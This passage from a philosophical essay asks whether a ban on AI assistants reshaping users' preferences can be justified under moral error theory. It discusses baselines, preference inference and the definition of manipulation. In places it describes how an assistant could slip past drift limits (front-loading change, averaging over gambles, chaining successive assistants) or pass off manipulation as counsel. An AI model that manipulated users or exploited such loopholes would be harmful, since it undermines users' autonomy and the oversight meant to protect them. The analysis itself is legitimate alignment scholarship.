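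These limits therefore restrict slow change. They also protect preferences of every order, because θ includes them all, but this protection depends on the distance measure *d*. If the designers choose a *d* that gives second-order preferences very little weight, the assistant can remove Ada's objection with almost no increase in measured distance.

The formulas also have gaps. Kanwal and Tran say that δ_max limits the speed of change, but as written it limits the distance from the baseline, so the assistant could take all 10 points in the first month. The distance is also measured between expected preferences. A policy with an even chance of moving Ada to 150 or to 50 has an expected value of 100, so it counts as no change, though it is certain to change her a great deal. Finally, the limits apply to one AI over one period. If a new assistant arrived each year and used her current preferences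 as its baseline, ten assistants could take 10 points each and move her from 100 to 0.

The limits do make later approval more trustworthy. If Ada's preferences in December are close to what they would have been anyway, she would probably have given much the same approval without the shaping, unless she was nearly undecided and a small push was enough to change her answer. But if a video company had already changed her preferences before the period began, the baseline would start from the preferences it gave her.

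Ada could supply some of the missing pieces herself. She might say that her assistant may influence her about as much as a good friend would, which gives a baseline and a rough limit based on a preference she actually has. Few people could choose a value for *B* or a measure of distance, and most have probably never thought about a baseline, so designers would have to choose for them. Kanwal and Tran meant their framework to include values, since the AI's goal in it is a person's well-being, including "objective dimensions of human flourishing". An error theorist would have to replace that goal with people's preferences and let people choose their own baselines. But before Ada told the assistant how much influence a good friend should have, someone could already have shaped her idea of it.

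## Does the ban still need a value that no one's preferences supply?

If Ada has never thought about a baseline, the designers of her assistant have to choose one for her. They also have to make several other choices before the assistant can respect her stability preference. Someone who believes in objective values can say that some of these choices are correct. An error theorist has to say that they rest on someone's preferences, which may not be Ada's.

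### Which reasons survive error theory?

Mackie accepted hypothetical imperatives, which depend on what someone wants, because desires and causes are ordinary parts of the world. A friend who tells you to go to bed now, for example, usually assumes that you want a decent night's sleep, and would withdraw the advice if you didn't. "Don't murder children" is a categorical imperative because it applies even to someone who wants to murder them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's arguments for the moral error theory* explains that Mackie objected to categorical imperatives only when they are presented as objectively valid.

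Mackie also accepted reasons that depend on institutions. The rules of chess give a player a reason to move a bishop diagonally, even if he would rather move it another way. Mackie thought it natural to say that a stranger's suffering gives me a reason to help, whether or not I want to. But he held that a human institution makes this true, and that logic doesn't require anyone to join it.

The philosopher Jonas Olson gives a more exact version. According to *Moral Error Theory*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he examines four arguments that moral facts would be too strange to believe in, and accepts one. It concerns facts that favour an action *irreducibly*, meaning that the favouring isn't just a matter of the action satisfying a desire, following a norm or fulfilling a role. Olson thinks that moral claims imply such facts and that there aren't any. His argument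 doesn't rule out reasons that come from desires, norms and roles.

(*Mackie's* own position is disputed. *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* argues that he believed in moral values but considered them subjective. On either reading, a ban has to rest on people's concerns.)

### Ada's reason and the designer's reason

Ada prefers that nobody change what she wants, so she has a reason to switch off her assistant's recommendations, pay for a different assistant or vote for a ban. But suppose Ines runs the company that makes Ada's current assistant. It is less clear that Ada's preference gives Ines a reason to do anything.

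In *The Metaphysics of Reasons*, Olson notes that we would normally say my headache is a reason for you to offer me an aspirin. An error theorist can agree if you are fond of me or are the nurse on duty, because your desire or role connects my headache to your action. Without such a connection, he has to say that you have no reason. Lillehammer, in *Projection, Indeterminacy and Moral Skepticism*, attributes a similar view to the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought that claims that someone has a reason regardless of their desires are false, incoherent or misleadingly expressed.

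Like the headache, Ada's preference gives Ines a reason if Ines cares about her customers, worries about losing them or wants to obey the law. If Ines cares only about the money she makes from videos, she can know exactly how Ada feels and ignore it.

Ines wouldn't want her own preferences changed either, but she can consistently want to change Ada's, just as a chess player can want to win without wanting his opponent to win. A principle that similar people deserve similar treatment would rule this out, but an error theorist can offer that principle only as something Ines might want to live by.

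The first premise of the internal argument makes this gap easy to miss. An assistant that already aims to satisfy people's preferences has to count Ada's. But Ines decides whether to give it that aim, and the argument assumes she already has.

### A rule that people want

An error theorist can reply that many people want others left alone. Ines may find preference shaping distasteful, her customers may want protection from it, and voters may want that protection for people they will never meet. If so, they all have a reason to support a ban, and an error theorist requires nothing more of any law. Speed limits, for example, rest on people's wish to travel safely.

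According to Kalf (2018), in *Mackie's Conceptual Reform Moral Error Theory*, Mackie hoped to rebuild morality so that people would make only moral claims that their desires can support, and thought they could reshape their moral system to promote whatever they value. People value cooperation, but calculation alone won't secure it, because someone who keeps agreements only when doing so benefits him will be tempted to cheat whenever he expects to get away with it.

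Ines faces that temptation. Suppose preference shaping would earn her company €10 million a year, and the fine for it is €30 million. If *p* is the chance of being caught, shaping earns the company 10 − 30*p* million on average, so it pays whenever *p* is below one in three. The chance may well be lower than that, because people who are happy with their new tastes don't complain. A company whose staff think preference shaping is shameful won't do the calculation at all. This gives even an error theorist a reason to want people to see breaking the ban as wrong, and not only as a financial risk. Olson similarly recommends that we keep our moral beliefs in everyday life, partly because they help us resist temptation, and reserve our scepticism for philosophical discussion.

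An error theorist can also accept much of what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose. They think a good assistant lets a person's values grow and doesn't manipulate that person. If people define the role that way, an assistant that manipulates Ada is a bad assistant in the same way that some chess moves are illegal.

They also suggest two ways to justify a veto. Most users might enjoy a language model that reproduces copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders could have a right to refuse. One reason is that people owe each other respect, which requires taking claims of ownership seriously. The other is that everyone would prefer to let copyright holders refuse if they properly understood the costs and benefits. The same two reasons could justify a veto over changes to one's own preferences. An error theorist can use only the second, which depends on what people would prefer with that understanding,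 rather than what they prefer now.

### When too few people care

In a country where everyone was like Karim and didn't mind being changed, nobody would have this kind of reason to ban preference shaping. Foreigners might object, and earlier generations might have wanted to prevent the country from becoming like this, since people can have preferences about what happens after they die. But those preferences would give the present inhabitants no reason to bring back a ban. A believer in objective values could say that the country had lost something important, while an error theorist could say only that it had lost something people used to want.

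Weak preferences can also fail to justify a ban. Suppose 55 of every 100 voters oppose preference shaping, but each would pay only one euro a month to prevent it. If a ban would make assistants three euros a month more expensive, even these voters have a reason to reject it.

The hardest case is a majority that wants shaping, such as one that wants a religious minority to give up its faith. Its members' preferences give them the same kind of reason to change the minority as other voters have to ban such changes. An error theorist can fight them or warn them that they may be next, but can't say, as a believer in objective values can, that they are mistaken about what is right. Saying so won't protect the minority unless the majority comes to agree, but it gives the minority's defenders a claim that doesn't depend on how many people share it.

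### Five choices and who makes them

Even people who want a ban have to decide what it covers. The table lists five choices the argument requires and whether the preferences of the people the ban protects could settle each one.

| Choice | Could their own preferences settle it? | Who else could? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether second-order preferences count | Only if such preferences already count | Designers, when they define the target |
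| Whether they get a veto | Only if designers agree not to weigh the request | Designers or lawmakers |
| Which standpoint to use | No, if the earlier and later selves disagree | Whoever decides, by what they want then |
| Whether to cover people who don't object | No, since these people have no relevant preference | Voters, parents or designers |
| Which baseline to use | Only for people who have one in mind | Designers or regulators |

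The circle in the first row is fairly harmless, because a target that includes all of people's preferences already includes their second-order ones, and leaving them out would need a reason. How much weight to give them is harder to settle. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak second-order preference should not automatically override a strong first-order one. Ada's preferences settle the matter if that "should" describes how she herself ranks the two, but not if it expresses a view about the right way to weigh preferences.

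An error theorist can add that Ines has to decide now, using her current preferences. Her customer is the Ada who loves the violin, since the Ada who loves videos doesn't exist yet. If Ines wants to please the customer she has, she will choose the earlier standpoint. This argument isn't circular, but it depends on Ines's preference rather than Ada's.

The baseline is harder for designers to choose. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, discusses a proposal to penalise an AI for moving a person's values away from a baseline in which it does nothing. He objects that even plain facts can change what people want. If the assistant tells Ada that her violin contains illegally traded wood, she may no longer want to play it, and the penalty would then apply. Byrnes also considers comparing her with an idealised copy who has unlimited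 time to think in good conditions, but he isn't sure that the copy would reach a definite result or stay sane.

Someone also has to choose the ideal that defines idealised preferences. Franklin and colleagues hold that these ideals are second-order preferences, but this helps the error theorist only when a person has one clear ideal. Ada might trust calm reflection in the morning and her feelings after a concert at night. Then she needs a further preference to decide between them, or the designers have to decide for her. More information won't always help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when people's values drift or they transform themselves, the later preferences needn't be better informed than the earlier ones.

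### Can an AI find out what someone prefers?

All five choices assume that the assistant can tell what Ada prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that it can't do this from her behaviour alone. They describe a person with two parts. The reward function *R* gives a number to each action in each situation, according to how much she wants it. The planner *p* turns those wants into behaviour, and includes all her biases and mistakes. Her behaviour in every possible situation is her policy, π, so

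*p*(*R*) = π.

Suppose the assistant knows π perfectly. For any *R* at all, some planner will produce π, since a planner could simply produce π whatever the person wants. If Ada watches videos every evening, at least three absurd explanations fit everything she does:

- She wants exactly what she does at each moment, and never makes a mistake.
- She wants nothing, but behaves this way anyway.
- She wants the opposite of whatever she does, and always chooses the action she likes least.

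Scientists often handle this kind of problem by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. They show that, in any reasonable programming language, the absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible. They argue less formally that a sensible explanation is more complicated, because it has to specify when Ada's weaknesses mislead her and by how much. Also, if both parts of a sensible explanation are reversed, so that she wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way, the result is about as simple as the original. An assistant that relied on simplicity could therefore conclude that she hates the violin when she loves it.

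The paper applies the same analysis to manipulation. When the assistant manipulates Ada, it may shape her preferences, so that she then acts rationally on new ones. Or it may push her into acting against preferences that haven't changed. Both explanations fit all her behaviour, including what she says about herself. If the second is correct, a ban worded only in terms of preference change might not apply.

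Armstrong and Mindermann suggest counting an AI as overriding someone's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour serves that function badly. They note that this measure has no natural zero. An assistant that failed to make Ada perfectly rational would also count as overriding her, so the designers would again need to choose a baseline.

To choose between explanations, an observer needs what the paper calls *normative assumptions* about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The paper compares this to Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. But these assumptions aren't necessarily moral. For example, an error theorist can believe that people usually mean what they say when they are calm. The theorem therefore doesn't show that designers need objective values. It also doesn't show that people have no preferences,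 or that nobody can discover them. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so people must share some assumptions. They hope that a few such assumptions and enough data will be sufficient to infer preferences.

Looking inside a person might also help separate what she wants from what she believes. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have taken his confidence as a sign that his hand is even better. If Alice were a computer program, we could tell which explanation was right from her code, provided we knew what its variables stood for. A brain is harder to interpret because nobody has identified what each part represents.

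The theorem does create a problem for the first premise, which refers to the preferences people actually have. Ada's preferences can't settle which assumptions to use, because the assistant needs assumptions to work out what she prefers. A designer who thinks habits reveal preferences will conclude that she has come to love videos, while one who thinks people can be trapped by their habits may conclude that she still loves the violin. If they ask Ada which of them is right, her answer is only more behaviour to interpret. An error theorist can accept that the designers must assume something, but then can't say that the ban follows from people's preferences alone.

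### Can anyone define what the ban forbids?

A preference against manipulation doesn't help much if nobody can say what manipulation is. Byrnes doubts that anyone can define it well enough to stop a very capable AI from finding a way around the definition. He thinks we call something manipulation when we trace an action back to somebody else's free will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we feel that Bob's will caused the press. This intuition treats a person's will as uncaused, but everyone's desires depend on biology and circumstances. An AI that understood someone well enough would see how to alter their desires, just as it sees how to alter anything else.

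Byrnes adds that we tend to call influence "counsel" when we like it and "manipulation" when we don't. An AI that wanted to avoid manipulation could therefore influence people a great deal and call it counsel. Designers could instead make an AI indifferent to what people end up wanting. Byrnes rejects this for the systems he has in mind, because an AI can't explain a difficult idea well without caring whether the listener understands it, and what people believe affects what they want. Designers could also train the AI on people's own judgements of good and bad influence, but he worries that it would slowly shift those judgements.

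He even asks why he should want to avoid manipulation if the idea is confused. An error theorist can answer that wanting something doesn't require a theory of it. Ada can object to lies, hidden tests on her mood and clips timed for when she is tired, without defining what they have in common. A law could list such practices and add new ones as companies invent them. That might work reasonably well against Ines. But a list of dislikes is weak protection against the AI Byrnes is worried about, which would be far better than any company at finding what the list leaves out.

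### Does it matter where the wish for a ban came from?

Evolution may have given people both their dislike of being changed and their dislike of seeing others changed. Philosophers use *evolutionary debunking arguments* to challenge values that have such origins. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, illustrate these arguments with a pill that makes you believe baobab trees are native to Australia. Learning about the pill removes your justification for the belief, though the belief may still be true. Similarly, if natural selection shaped our values without regard to what is really valuable, we may have no justification for thinking them correct.

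A preference doesn't have to be correct in this way. Ada can love the violin whatever evolution had to do with it. But Dale and Saad give two reasons why debunking arguments can still bear on an AI that aims at her preferences. People may want an AI to take such arguments into account, or to follow experts who do. If Ada would rather not keep wishes that she has only because they helped her ancestors survive, the AI has to consider the origin of her wish not to have her preferences changed.

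Their other reason is about what AI should aim for. They doubt that it should simply follow human preferences, since some people are sadists, and they point out that a sufficiently general debunking argument also applies to our judgements about which aim is right. A designer who says that AI *ought* to satisfy preferences has to answer that argument. Ines doesn't have to answer it if she says only that she wants to build an AI that satisfies them, because she is then just reporting a wish. The argument can change that wish only if she cares where her wishes come from.

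### Values, or only more preferences?

Some people will conclude that the ban does need such a value. Somebody has to decide whose standpoint counts, what Karim is owed and how to interpret Ada's evenings, and people who make such decisions usually think that some answers are better than others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that when an AI could follow several sets of preferences, it isn't clear which one it should follow "without additional normative considerations". On this view, the defence starts from Ada's preferences but relies on judgements about fairness and respect at every difficult point.

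An error theorist can describe the same decisions differently. On this view, designers choose a baseline because they want certain results. The data don't settle which baseline to choose, but that doesn't make the choice a discovery about objective value. The error theorist can admit that the ban depends on the wishes of people other than those it protects, and say he never expected it to rest on anything except people's wishes.

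The two views differ most over what to say to a designer who chooses differently. Suppose Ines wants to protect the Ada of January, while a rival wants to build whichever Ada will be happiest in December. The philosopher Stephen Finlay, whose argument the Notre Dame review discusses, thinks most people share enough values for moral arguments to make sense even if no values are objective. If he is right, Ines can appeal to something her rival already cares about, such as how he would feel if someone did this to his daughter. Olson replies that some disagreements, such as those between socialists and neoliberals, are more fundamental than that. If this is one of them, an error theorist will expect the two companies to settle it by bargaining, lobbying or taking each other's customers. A believer in objective values may expect the same, but will add that one side could still be wrong.
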